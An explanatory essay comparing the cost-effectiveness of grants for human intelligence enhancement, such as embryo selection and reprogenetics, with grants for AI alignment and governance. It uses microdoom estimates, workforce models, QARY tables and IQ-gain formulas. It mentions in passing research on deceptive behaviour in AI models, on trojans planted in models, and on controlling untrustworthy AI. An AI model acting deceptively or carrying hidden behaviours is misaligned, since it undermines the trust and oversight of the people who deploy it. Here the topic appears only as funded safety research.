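# Intelligence enhancement or AI safety grants: how the cost-effectiveness estimates work

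## What is being compared, and in what unit

Some researchers and philanthropists think that advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could otherwise become. They worry most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can match or outdo people at nearly any intellectual task, because humans might fail to control it. Donors who want to lower this risk mostly pay for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, or for governance work, which tries to improve the laws, treaties and company rules under which people build AI. A small group of writers proposes using the money to make people more intelligent, on the theory that smarter people could solve problems that today's researchers cannot.

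A donor with a million dollars wants to know which option lowers the risk most. Charity evaluators in global health answer similar questions by counting deaths averted, but nobody can do that for a catastrophe that happens once or never. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a review of ways to set a funding bar, lists randomised trials as impossible in this field and natural experiments as unlikely. The estimates therefore come from models, in which somebody guesses each input and multiplies the guesses.

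### Where the comparison comes from

The idea predates the current generation of AI systems. An early proposal on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate on AI risk, was to invest in cloning or embryo selection and delay AI until the resulting geniuses had grown up and could work on safety.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen now makes the case at the greatest length. He spent about a decade on alignment research, much of it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, and concluded that the problem is extremely hard and that more money currently does little to solve it. He now runs the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes genetic technologies for parents and takes donations for that purpose, so he has a stake in the answer. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he asks whether human intelligence amplification (HIA), his name for enhancement, raises or lowers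 existential risk from AGI. He expects it to lower the risk and asks readers for counterarguments.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, support enhancement in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a web page that accompanies their book on AI risk. They argue that people a step or two beyond Einstein might learn to tell a real solution from one that only sounds clever, which today's alignment researchers cannot reliably do. They present enhancement as one option among several, call it very uncertain, and insist that the AI companies must shut down first. GeneSmith, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, focuses on the biology and has argued for gene editing in embryos and adults.

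Critics dispute different steps in the argument. One view in *Against doom and pause AI* is that a biological leap in intelligence leaves the alignment problem unsolved and arguably makes it worse, since people would then have to align the enhanced humans as well. Others replied to *New cause area* (2026), which Benson-Tilsen posted as TsviBT on the Effective Altruism Forum, where donors and researchers debate how to do the most good per dollar. Riccardo Zucco thinks that AGI may well arrive before any enhanced child grows up, but would keep enhancement as a hedge. David T doubted that a donor could find any tractable project to fund, and asked what share of the world's smartest people work on reducing existential risk now.

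### What each kind of grant pays for

An alignment grant typically pays salaries and computing costs for people who study how AI models work inside, test them for deceptive behaviour, or look for ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. If the work succeeds, it produces a technique that developers still have to use. A governance grant pays for policy analysis, drafting rules, contacts between governments, or advocacy, including campaigns for a pause or ban on AGI development. Successful governance work leads to limits on what developers do, which somebody has to enforce.

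Intelligence enhancement covers any biological or technical method that raises people's cognitive ability, before birth or in adulthood. Researchers usually measure the gain in IQ points or standard deviations (SD), where one SD is 15 IQ points.

The mildest genetic route is embryo screening. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation often have several embryos. A laboratory reads each embryo's DNA and computes a polygenic score, a number that predicts a trait such as IQ by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents can then pick the embryo with the highest score. The gain is modest because they can choose only among the embryos the two of them produced.

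Screening is the simplest form of reprogenetics, the technology that lets parents choose or change a future child's genome. The stronger forms build a better genome than chance would offer. Benson-Tilsen's survey, *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, lists several methods, such as editing stem cells many times over, picking out the best chromosomes from a set of cells, and running repeated rounds of selection on cells that go through meiosis (the division that shuffles a parent's genes into eggs and sperm) in the laboratory. He thinks biologists already know well enough which variants to favour, and that the main bottleneck is the epigenomic state, the pattern of chemical marks that controls which genes are active. Cells grown in a dish carry the wrong marks to develop into a healthy baby, and nobody yet knows how to reset them reliably.

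Adult methods would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. The candidates include gene editing in the brain cells of living people, transplants of lab-grown neurons, and implants that add connections between brain areas or between two brains. Each has a serious obstacle. For example, current electrodes kill more neurons than they record from, and the survey's guess is that a large gain in problem-solving would take more than a million connections, while today's implants supply fewer than ten thousand. Benson-Tilsen expects adult methods to take decades to develop without a very large programme behind them.

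The remaining route is public health. Lead damages children's brains, so a campaign that removes it from paint raises the average ability of a population. In the discussion under Benson-Tilsen's post, Tyler Kolota estimated that one charity's lead work costs less than $1 per IQ point and doubted that any other intervention could beat it. Benson-Tilsen agreed that such work deserves priority, but he wants what he calls strong amplification, or strong enhancement, which means many people about seven SD above the mean. Lead removal would not produce them. By his figures, one person in a billion reaches six SD and one in a trillion reaches seven, so the world today should have about eight people at six SD and probably none at seven.

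This is why cost per IQ point, the natural unit for enhancement, is not enough to compare even the enhancement routes with each other. A point gained by a child with lead poisoning and a point gained at the top of the scale may both be worth having, but the first affects AI risk by raising a society's general competence, and the second by making a few people better able to solve a particular problem.

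### The next dollar, and what would have happened without it

A marginal grant is the next dollar added to a field's existing funding. It can be worth far less than the field's average dollar, because the best projects tend to get funded first. Benson-Tilsen relies on this in *FAQ*, his 2026 answer to the objection that AGI will come too soon for reprogenetics to matter. He asks whether the reader would rather be the 3000th person in AI safety, the 300th in AI regulation or the 3rd in accelerating enhancement.

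He gives no source for the head counts, and being the third person in a field is an advantage only if there is useful work for a third person to do. The counts also leave out the geneticists, stem-cell biologists and fertility companies who already develop the component technologies for their own reasons. Benson-Tilsen cites their work in the same *FAQ* as a reason to expect reprogenetics to work, but it is also a reason to expect that some of the progress would happen without the donor's help.

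What matters to the donor is the counterfactual effect, the difference between the world with the grant and the world without it. For risk this is a subtraction:

*effect of a grant = probability of catastrophe without the grant − probability of catastrophe with it*

*How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off* (2021) is a forum question about how much effective altruists (the "EA" of the title) should pay to reduce existential risk. One commenter applies the same subtraction to the whole community of roughly 100 existential-risk researchers, then asks how many of them would have done the work without the money. A safety grant to someone who would have found another funder has almost no counterfactual effect. Similarly, if an enhancement method would arrive eventually anyway, a grant for it buys only acceleration, the number of years by which the method works sooner.

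### The microdoom

Effects of this kind are tiny fractions, so writers on AI risk measure them in microdooms. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe, and 10,000 microdooms make one percentage point. The reduction is absolute, so a fall in risk from 20% to 10% and a fall from 70% to 60% are both 100,000 microdooms.

Microdooms make it easy to restate what a funder would pay. *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off* gives a figure of about $100 million, at the current margin, for a well-supported 0.01% reduction in existential risk. That is 100 microdooms at $1 million each. The writer later stressed that the figure was off the cuff and that the true price should probably be higher. It is a guide to what price donors should accept and doesn't estimate how much any grant reduces the risk.

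Some estimates use other units. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, a 2026 calculator, combines the level of AI risk, the tractability of the work, the chance that someone else would have done it and the number of people at stake. It gives the result as the amount one would have to donate to charities recommended by GiveWell, a global health charity evaluator, to do as much good. Converting microdooms to donations is simple if one counts only the eight billion people alive today. A microdoom then saves 8,000 lives in expectation, which equals $40 million in donations at roughly $5,000 per life through the best health charities. Anyone who also counts future generations will get a far larger dollar figure, while the figure in microdooms stays the same. Microdooms therefore let a donor compare two grants without first deciding how much the distant future matters, which is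 a good reason to prefer them here.

*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* recommends intermediate outputs more firmly than direct estimates of risk reduction, which get only a "maybe". That is sensible advice for choosing between two alignment grants, because counting trained researchers or useful papers may be enough. It fails for comparisons across fields, because nobody has a way to convert papers on model internals into IQ points.

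Estimates in microdooms also depend on definitions and assumptions that people disagree about. The forum question above counts any event that permanently cuts the value of the future below half of its potential, while other writers count only extinction, so the same grant can score differently under the two definitions. Estimates also depend on how long the danger is expected to last. Suppose two people agree that a grant lowers the risk over the next ten years by a certain amount, but one thinks the danger ends after that and the other thinks it lasts for centuries. The first will credit the grant with many more microdooms, because the second thinks most of the danger comes after those ten years.

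### The general formula

A grant lowers the risk only if several things go right in turn, which gives the formula its shape:

*microdooms per dollar = (size of effect × probability of success × probability of arriving in time × net sign) ÷ cost*

The size of the effect is how much the risk falls if everything works. For an alignment grant, it depends on how much of the danger the technique removes and how many developers adopt it. For enhancement, it depends on how many people use the method (its uptake), how much abler they or their children become, and what share of them go on to work on AI risk. The probability of success is the chance that the project produces its intended result. The probability of arriving in time is the chance that the result is ready before AGI arrives. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, since multiplying them would otherwise be wrong.

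Net sign accounts for the possibility that an intervention raises the risk it aims to lower. Alignment techniques can make AI products more useful and so speed up development, and intelligence enhancement may produce very able people who choose to build AGI. If help and harm would be equally large, the net sign is the probability of help minus the probability of harm. It ranges from 1 to −1, and an 80% chance of help with a 20% chance of harm gives 0.6.

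Suppose two grants cost $1 million each. The first pays for alignment work that would avert 500 microdooms if it succeeded, with a 2% chance of success, a 90% chance of arriving in time and a net sign of 0.8. It averts 500 × 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 7.2 microdooms in expectation. The second pays for enhancement research that would avert 5,000 if it succeeded, with the same 2% chance of success, a 20% chance of arriving in time and a net sign of 0.6, so it averts 12 in expectation. If its chance of arriving in time were 10% instead of 20%, it would avert 6, fewer than the first grant. People who disagree only about AI timelines can therefore rank the two grants in opposite orders, even though the second would avert ten times as many microdooms if it succeeded.

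The formula counts only effects that pass through existential risk, so a donor who cares about other effects has to add them separately. Reprogenetics could prevent a great deal of disease, and lead removal improves health whatever happens with AI. But a commenter called huw objected to TsviBT's post, arguing that repeated discussion of eugenics damages effective altruists' work in poor countries and drives people away from the movement. Another, titotal, expected discrimination and worse between populations that adopt enhancement and populations that ban it.

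### Attempts at a direct comparison

The safety literature has few explicit cost-effectiveness models. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (September 2025), Michael Dickens knew of only one set, which Nuño Sempere built in 2021. Dickens wants more people to try, though he concedes that readers would dispute the inputs and that small changes would swing the results. Writers on enhancement mostly use IQ points and standard deviations. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview* opens with a summary table of methods whose figures he repeatedly describes as made up. The two fields seldom share a unit, and direct comparisons between them are mostly informal.

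Perhaps the most direct comparison is in an exchange under TsviBT's post in March 2026. Zucco asked whether an extra dollar for enhancement would do more against AI risk than a dollar for alignment. Benson-Tilsen answered that the marginal dollar is much better spent on a global ban on AGI research, on enhancement, or on both, than on more alignment research. He called this opinion controversial and guessed that Yudkowsky and Soares would share it. He ranks enhancement above alignment research but not above governance, since campaigning for a ban is governance work. Elsewhere in the post he guesses that getting strong enhancement in 40 years instead of 50 would cut existential risk by roughly a percentage point, or 10,000 microdooms, but he doesn't estimate what gaining those ten years would cost. At the price above of $1 million per microdoom, they would be worth up to $10 billion to a donor.

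The *FAQ* comes closer to giving an exchange rate. Benson-Tilsen argues that if humanity has a single long-term way out of the danger, reaching it one year sooner is worth as much as making a pause in AI development last one year longer. Either change removes a year in which AGI could arrive before anyone is ready for it. On that assumption, a donor could compare a governance grant with an enhancement grant by their cost per year gained. The comparison leaves out alignment research because Benson-Tilsen does not expect it to succeed without smarter people. For anyone who gives it a reasonable chance, there is more than one way out, and the one-for-one rate no longer holds.

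## What a marginal alignment or governance grant buys

Most published estimates of what safety grants buy are based on the number of workers funded. Salaries are a large part of grant spending, so an analyst can guess how much risk the whole field removes, work out one additional worker's share, and divide that by the worker's cost. An early project abstract on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, proposed a model of this kind for AI safety with diminishing returns, where each new worker adds less than the one before.

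The simplest worked estimate is a set of three small models posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023. Their author calls them extremely naive and assumes an existential risk from AI of more than 20%.

### One more career, three ways

The logarithmic model supposes that the AI safety workforce has an ideal size, N, and that a field of that size would lower existential risk by an amount R. A smaller field of n workers then achieves

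*risk averted = R × ln(n) ÷ ln(N)*

where ln is the natural logarithm. One worker averts nothing, since ln(1) is zero, and N workers avert the full R. The author set R at 20 percentage points and N at 100,000. Each tenfold increase in the workforce is then worth 4 points, so going from 10 people to 100 does as much good as going from 10,000 to 100,000. A field of 350 people, the size the author assumed at the time, already averts about 10 points.

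The effect of one more worker is the slope of this curve, R ÷ (n × ln N). R is 20 percentage points, or 200,000 microdooms, and N is 100,000, so ln N is about 11.5. At n = 350, the next career averts just under 50 microdooms. The author reports 49.

Doubling R doubles the estimate, and doubling the number of people already in the field halves it. The ideal size, N, matters much less, since raising it from 100,000 to 10 million only lowers the estimate from 49 to 35. R is therefore the input most worth debating, and the author offers no evidence for it. If even a huge safety field would lower the risk by only 2 points, the estimate would be a tenth as large.

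The Pareto model divides credit for a total reduction of 10 points among the 350 people already in the field. It uses a Pareto distribution, a very lopsided curve in which 10% of the people produce 90% of the results. The mean is 100,000 ÷ 350, or 286 microdooms averted per person. The median is only 31, and even a person at the 90th percentile averts 269, less than the mean.

One reader objected that these figures do not depend on the ideal size of the field, although one more person ought to matter less if the field needed ten million people than if it needed 100,000. The objection is right, because 286 is an average over the people who already work in the field. In the logarithmic model, the average contribution of 350 workers is also about 290 microdooms, six times the 49 that the next worker adds, so 49 is the relevant figure for a funder paying for the next worker.

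The uneven distribution of impact is still useful to know about, because a grantmaker who could reliably identify people in the top tenth would avert many times more microdooms than one who funds typical people, who avert 31 each. The argument for enhancement also depends on a few exceptional people doing most of the good.

In the linear model, each person who joins the field lowers the risk by the same amount. If growing the field from 350 people to 10,000 would lower the risk by 10 percentage points, each of the 9,650 newcomers averts about 10 microdooms.

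### How many people work on AI safety now

The figure of 350 is out of date. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, or 1,100 in all, as of September 2025. The same author counted 400 in 2022. Technical headcount has grown by about 21% a year.

The count covers people at organisations that explicitly work on AI safety, and several commenters thought it too low. One, an academic, said it missed university researchers who work on safety without using the label, as well as Chinese institutes. It also overcounts in places. A commenter from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which is listed at 25 people, guessed that only a quarter of the centre's work concerned the governance of transformative AI. 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser, puts the number of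 people working on major AI risks at several thousand when it includes researchers at AI companies and universities, according to the online reference page *Safety Research & Resources*.

A count of 1,100 people is low, and 3,000 is a reasonable guess for a wider count. The logarithmic model gives about 16 microdooms for the next career at 1,100 people and 5.8 at 3,000, which is less than an eighth of the 2023 figure. At 3,000 people, the field would have averted 13.9 percentage points of risk in total, 3.7 more than at 350 people.

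The number could soon fall further, because AI safety research fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish their programmes in 2026. The better-documented fellowships report that around 80% of their alumni stay in the field, though the share is probably lower for short or remote courses. Organisations say they lack senior researchers to supervise these newcomers. The logarithmic and linear models treat workers as interchangeable, so they probably overstate the value of one more junior researcher and understate the value of a good research manager.

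### From careers to dollars

Turning microdooms per career into a price requires the cost of a career. Suppose it is $4 million, which would cover 20 years at $200,000 a year for salary, computing and overheads. The logarithmic model then gives these prices:

| People in the field | Microdooms averted by one more career | Price per microdoom |
|---|---|---|
| 350 (the 2023 model) | 49 | $80,000 |
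| 1,100 (the September 2025 count) | 16 | $250,000 |
| 3,000 (a wider count) | 5.8 | $690,000 |

A year of that person's work costs $200,000 and averts 0.29 microdooms at the wider count of 3,000 people. The $4 million is only an illustration, and the real figure could be much higher or lower. Safety researchers may cost much more than $200,000 a year once computing is included. At $500,000 a year, the cost rises to about $1.7 million per microdoom. The model also doesn't account for when AGI arrives. If it arrives in eight years, only eight years of salary count, and if the person still averts 5.8 microdooms in that time, the cost at $200,000 a year falls to about $280,000 per microdoom.

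Grants for training look cheaper because they pay only for a newcomer's first months. Manifund (2025), a non-profit funding platform, lists $60 million from Open Philanthropy over two to three years for MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025), MATS admits scholars in cohorts of around 100, and over 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. It runs about two cohorts a year, so the funding comes to roughly $125,000 to $190,000 for each person who ends up in the field. At 5.8 microdooms per person, the cost would be roughly $22,000 to $33,000 per microdoom. This estimate leaves out the salaries that other funders go on to pay, and it assumes that none of these people would have entered the field without MATS.

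### How much money the field already has

The marginal price also depends on other donors, who have recently been giving much more. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

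*AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) gives best guesses for eleven funders. The total is roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting where one funder gives through another. After Coefficient Giving, the largest are Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, with $350 million expected in 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI, with $250 million. The foundation's chair promised at least $1 billion of giving this year, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), but most of that will go to health, jobs and community programmes. Its AI budget also covers biological threats and the safety of young users.

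More money may follow if the AI companies sell shares to the public. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) links the next wave of safety funding to two such listings. For comparison, Stan reports that Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, runs on a grant of $36 million.

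The field may be unable to absorb some of this money. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models how much could reach AI safety, narrowly defined, over the next decade. In its base case, annual funding jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, but the field can responsibly spend only $0.92 billion of it that year and cannot absorb the full amount until 2033. Chuzeville presents this as a scenario, not a forecast. His starting figure of $0.22 billion for 2025 is well below the bulletin's total because his definition is stricter. Even so, Coefficient Giving's plans for 2026 make his figure for 2027 look low.

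One limit on spending is the number of people who can judge grants. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, says the organisation closed an open call for proposals so that its staff could spend their time seeking out and building new projects. A small donor with the time and knowledge to find a good project that the large funders never assessed may therefore achieve much more than the formula suggests. The logarithmic model gives such a grant the same value as one that replaces Coefficient Giving's money, because it includes workers but not funders.

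### Counting research-years instead of risk

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, commissioned a more detailed set of models to compare its own programmes. The models measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) instead of estimating risk. One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by an average machine learning research scientist at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI models resist inputs designed to fool them).

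Other kinds of work count for more or less than one. A professor's year counts as 10, and an engineer's or PhD student's as 0.1. A year of research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model, counts 10 times as much as a year on adversarial robustness, because CAIS rates it as 10 times as relevant. Each year of delay cuts the value of research by 20%. As with microdooms, only the difference a programme makes counts.

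In one simple example, a programme spends $100,000 on 100 researchers and shifts 1% of each one's effort towards safety for 60 years. Each produces 0.6 QARYs that would not otherwise have existed, so the programme yields 60, or 600 per $1 million. With the full set of adjustments, the models gave these results:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
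| Safety workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize contest for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Stipends for undergraduate researchers | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One talented scientist on trojans for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| One PhD student on trojans for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
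| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

The social event's estimated cost-effectiveness is 170 times that of hiring a scientist because it costs about $15 per participant, many participants are professors, and the model assumes it very slightly influences each one's research for years afterwards. Nobody has measured that influence. CAIS also points out that socials scale badly, so a donor with a million dollars couldn't buy 190 of them and expect the same return from each. The Atlas Fellowship figure deserves particular caution because the analysts had not discussed its inputs with the main organisers.

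How student programmes rank against programmes for working researchers depends mostly on the discount for delay. At 20% a year, one research year today is worth six research years eight years from now, which is about when an undergraduate finishes a PhD. Somebody who instead expects research to become 20% more valuable each year, because researchers will have more advanced models to study, would value one research year today at 0.23 of a research year then. According to the earlier Future of Life Institute abstract, timing also affects which work to support, with direct safety work preferable if human-level AI is coming soon and theory and capacity-building better suited to more distant scenarios.

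QARYs are easier to check than microdooms, because analysts can find out how many people attended a workshop and what they worked on next. But QARYs don't measure how much risk a year of research removes, and work by politicians, lobbyists or military leaders counts as zero, so the unit is unsuitable for most governance grants.

One could convert QARYs to microdooms by assuming that a year of work by the talented scientist in the table, worth 84 QARYs, averts the same 0.29 microdooms as a year of a safety career in the logarithmic model at 3,000 workers. At that rate, the NeurIPS workshop averted about 1.2 microdooms at roughly $90,000 each, and the Atlas Fellowship averted about 0.15 at roughly $60 million each. CAIS didn't propose this rate, and there is no evidence for it beyond the guess about R. But if the CAIS models are even roughly right, the comparison suggests that the choice between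 safety programmes can matter more than the average price of safety work.

### Published prices

Analysts have published several prices for reducing existential risk, usually per basis point, which is 0.01 percentage points or 100 microdooms. Converted to microdooms, they look like this:

| What the money buys | Price per microdoom | Range or rival figure |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety research | $270,000 (median) | $18,000 to $12.5 million |
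| AI safety work in general, 2026 | $1.2 million | none given |
| The three-billionth dollar spent on AI safety, papers from about 2021 | $2.5 million (median) | the mean is lower |
| Reform of powerful institutions | $100,000 | $7 million to $10 million |
| A pilot project for food production in a nuclear winter | $2.6 million | $22,000 to $27 million |

The figures for technical research come from the review of funding thresholds. Its method is similar to the Pareto model's. It estimates the good done by the whole safety community and the community's size, then credits a new researcher with a proportional share. This again gives an average, so the true cost per microdoom for the next researcher should be higher. The review also gives a mean cost of about $940 million per microdoom, but that figure is inflated by a few simulations in which safety research does almost nothing and each microdoom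 costs an enormous amount. For a donor with a fixed budget, the more useful figure is the average risk reduction per dollar, which is about 14 microdooms per $1 million, or $74,000 each.

The $1.2 million figure comes from a website that compares donors by the number of lives they save. A commenter from ALLFED, an organisation that works on feeding people after global disasters, thought it agreed fairly well with the $2.5 million in the earlier papers. The $2.5 million figure is for the three-billionth dollar, which seemed a long way off in 2021. At the 2026 rate, donors would spend $3 billion in less than two years, and the same commenter expects total spending to far exceed that amount.

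The range for institutional reform comes from a misunderstanding about scale. The analysts had estimated the effect of spending on institutions such as the Executive Office of the US President. A reader thought the model assumed about $10 billion per institution over a century, which gives $7 million to $10 million per microdoom. One of the analysts replied that it assumed a single commitment of $100 million per institution, and that the right figure was 100 basis points per billion dollars, or $100,000 per microdoom. He also asked readers to take the absolute numbers with a "super-extra-giant grain of salt", because the estimates were meant to rank institutions against each other.

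The estimate for the food project is unrelated to AI safety, but it is an example of a careful estimate elsewhere in the field. Marie Buhl of the research group Rethink Priorities produced it, and the top of the 70% confidence interval is more than a thousand times the bottom.

All these central prices are far below the $40 million that one microdoom is worth if a donor values present lives at what the best health charities pay to save them. But the thresholds review argues that a donor shouldn't pay that much if the same reduction in risk is available for less. Its author suggests setting the threshold by dividing all the money available for existential risk by all the risk there is to remove, which gave about $54,000 per microdoom at the time. A project that costs less than this is a very good buy. The threshold rises as more money becomes available. On Chuzeville's base case, donors would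 have about $55 billion for AI safety between 2028 and 2035, and spending all of it to remove 20 percentage points of risk would mean paying about $270,000 per microdoom.

### Policy grants

None of these prices is specific to AI policy. The institutional model comes closest, but it covers every kind of existential risk. The logarithmic model includes governance staff only by counting each one as another worker, which implies that drafting a treaty has the same effect as training a neural network.

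Estimates are lacking because policy work is harder to evaluate than a fellowship, whose alumni an analyst can follow. Laws are few, many people push for each one, and it may take years to find out whether a law did any good. One AI governance grantmaker has said that feedback in policy work is so weak and slow that experienced advocates often disagree strongly about which of their own actions helped.

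An estimate for a policy grant would need to include at least how much the grant changes the chance that a rule passes and how much the rule would lower the risk if passed and enforced. If a $2 million campaign raised the chance of a strong licensing law by a tenth of a percentage point, and the law would lower existential risk by one percentage point (10,000 microdooms), the campaign would avert 10 microdooms in expectation, at $200,000 each. That would be cheaper than alignment research at 3,000 workers. But if both guesses could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the cost per microdoom could be anywhere from $2,000 to $20 million. Benson-Tilsen's claim that campaigning for a ban beats alignment research therefore rests on judgement about politics, with no published model behind it.

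### What a whole country should spend

The most formal treatment of safety spending is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. Jones asks what share of GDP the United States should spend to lower the risk, counting only the lives of people alive today. He starts from the pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

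In his model, people choose between consuming their income and spending some of it to lower a one-time risk of extinction about a decade away. The risk falls with spending along an exponential curve:

*risk = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−α × spending)*

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending could remove, and α is the effectiveness of spending. The baseline sets δ₀ at 1% and φ at one half. Jones sets α by assuming that spending a full year of GDP would remove half of the removable risk. He values an American life at $10 million, the figure US agencies use. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. When he drew the inputs at random from wide ranges, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, though it was zero in a third of the runs.

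These answers look too high by Jones's own standard. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per American. It reduces risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version of the model appears to count only one year of lower consumption instead of ten. If it counted all ten, the optimal spending on the baseline inputs would be zero.

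The model can't be used to price a marginal grant. In the baseline, spending a year of US GDP, about $29 trillion, lowers risk by a quarter of a percentage point, or 2,500 microdooms, at an average of nearly $12 billion each. The curve is almost straight at the start, so even the first dollar reduces risk at about $8 billion per microdoom. That figure comes from estimating what a year of GDP would achieve and drawing a smooth curve back to zero spending. In reality, donors fund the best projects first, so the first billion should do far more good than the ten-thousandth. The thresholds review allows about the same sum, $30 trillion, for an imaginary effort by tens of millions of people that brings existential risk from 100% to zero.

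Jones also gives an estimate that is easier for a donor to use. He thinks it plausible that 1% more spending would lower the risk by at least 0.01% of its current level. If AI safety funding stays at $1.8 billion a year for ten years, 1% more costs $180 million. That would avert at least 20 microdooms if the risk is 20%, for at most $9 million each, or at least one if the risk is 1%, for at most $180 million. The logarithmic model gives a much lower cost. In that model, a 1% larger workforce averts about 173 microdooms whatever the size of the field, which comes to about $1 million each if headcount rises in proportion to funding.

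## What a dollar buys in enhancement research

Estimates for safety grants start from a single worker and arrive at a price per microdoom. Enhancement research has too few workers for that method, so its supporters instead quote the costs of different things. Benson-Tilsen estimates that enhancing one child might cost very roughly $100,000, using a method that nobody has yet developed. GeneSmith, in *How to Make Superbabies* (2025), puts the cost of significant progress on the methods themselves at "tens to hundreds of millions" of dollars, and guesses that $50 million would bring one important technique forward by about a year.

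Parents would pay to enhance their own children, much as they pay for IVF today, and investors already fund some of the development because fertility treatment sells. A donor who worries about AI is mostly paying to speed up development. A low price per child raises uptake, but it doesn't measure how much sooner a grant makes the method work.

All three prices depend on how large a gain each method produces.

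### Choosing among embryos

For embryo screening, a short formula gives the expected gain:

*gain = expected best of n × correlation of the score with IQ × spread among siblings*

The expected best of n is how many SDs above the average the highest of n random draws is expected to be. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The correlation is the square root of the share of variance that the score explains, so a score that explains 12% of the variance in IQ has a correlation of 0.35. Because siblings have the same two parents, the variance of the score among them is about half that of the population, which makes the spread 0.71 × 15, or 10.6 IQ points.

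With ten embryos, the gain is 1.54 × 0.35 × 10.6, or about 5.7 points. GeneSmith gets about 6. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom published a much-cited table in 2014 with figures twice as high, because they assumed that predicted IQ would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points among embryos. That requires a score that explains about half of the variance in IQ, four times as much as the 12% score.

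| Embryos to choose from | 12% score | 12% score, adjusted for siblings | *How to Make Superbabies* | Shulman and Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 7.6 | 10.5 | 18.8 |

The adjustment for siblings is needed because geneticists build these scores by comparing unrelated people. Some variants are associated with high IQ because the parents who carry them also provide a better home, or because of differences between social groups. Choosing among embryos of the same couple gains nothing from these associations. In the largest genetic study of educational attainment, the effects of a score for cognitive performance were 0.82 times as large between siblings as in the whole population. One critic of GeneSmith's figures cites a worse result, a correlation of only about 0.55 between effects estimated from the population and those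 estimated within families.

GeneSmith estimates that Heliospect's commercial embryo screening service gives a gain of 3 to 7 IQ points. GeneSmith used to work for another screening company and now runs one that develops gene editing, but the formula gives the same range for 3 to 20 embryos before the adjustment for siblings. Most couples should expect a gain in the lower half of the range, because a round of IVF usually leaves fewer than ten viable embryos and the best one may not implant. With five embryos, the gain is 4.3 points before the adjustment and 3.5 after it.

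Spending more on embryo selection does not help much. By GeneSmith's figures, going from 100 embryos to 200 adds one IQ point, and 500 embryos give a total gain of only 12 points. If biologists learned to make eggs from stem cells, a couple could have hundreds of embryos and still gain less than one standard deviation.

### Strong reprogenetics and the $100,000 child

For strong reprogenetics, Benson-Tilsen starts in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* from the same 12% score and supposes that a laboratory could raise a cell's genome by 10 SD on it. He multiplies this by the correlation between the score and the trait, which he rounds down to one third, to get a gain of at least 3.3 SD in the trait, or 50 IQ points. His preferred way of getting the 10 SD is iterated meiotic selection, which is repeated selection among cells that divide by meiosis in the laboratory.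 He thinks it would take a few months and very roughly $100,000, if somebody first works out how to make cells go through meiosis and keep growing in a dish.

A gain of 50 IQ points for $100,000 costs $2,000 per point, compared with an estimate of less than $1 per point for lead removal. Fifty points is about 3.3 SD, less than half of the seven SD that Benson-Tilsen wants. The average child of average parents would have an IQ of about 150, which roughly one person in 2,000 reaches now.

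If the children's IQs followed the usual bell curve around 150, about one in 10,000 would be seven SD above today's mean, compared with one in a trillion without enhancement. At $100,000 per child, that is around $1 billion for each person at seven SD. To bring the *average* child to seven SD with the same 10 SD of selection, geneticists would need a score that explains about half of the variance in IQ, as Shulman and Bostrom assumed. Children whose parents are far above average would also have a higher expected IQ before any selection.

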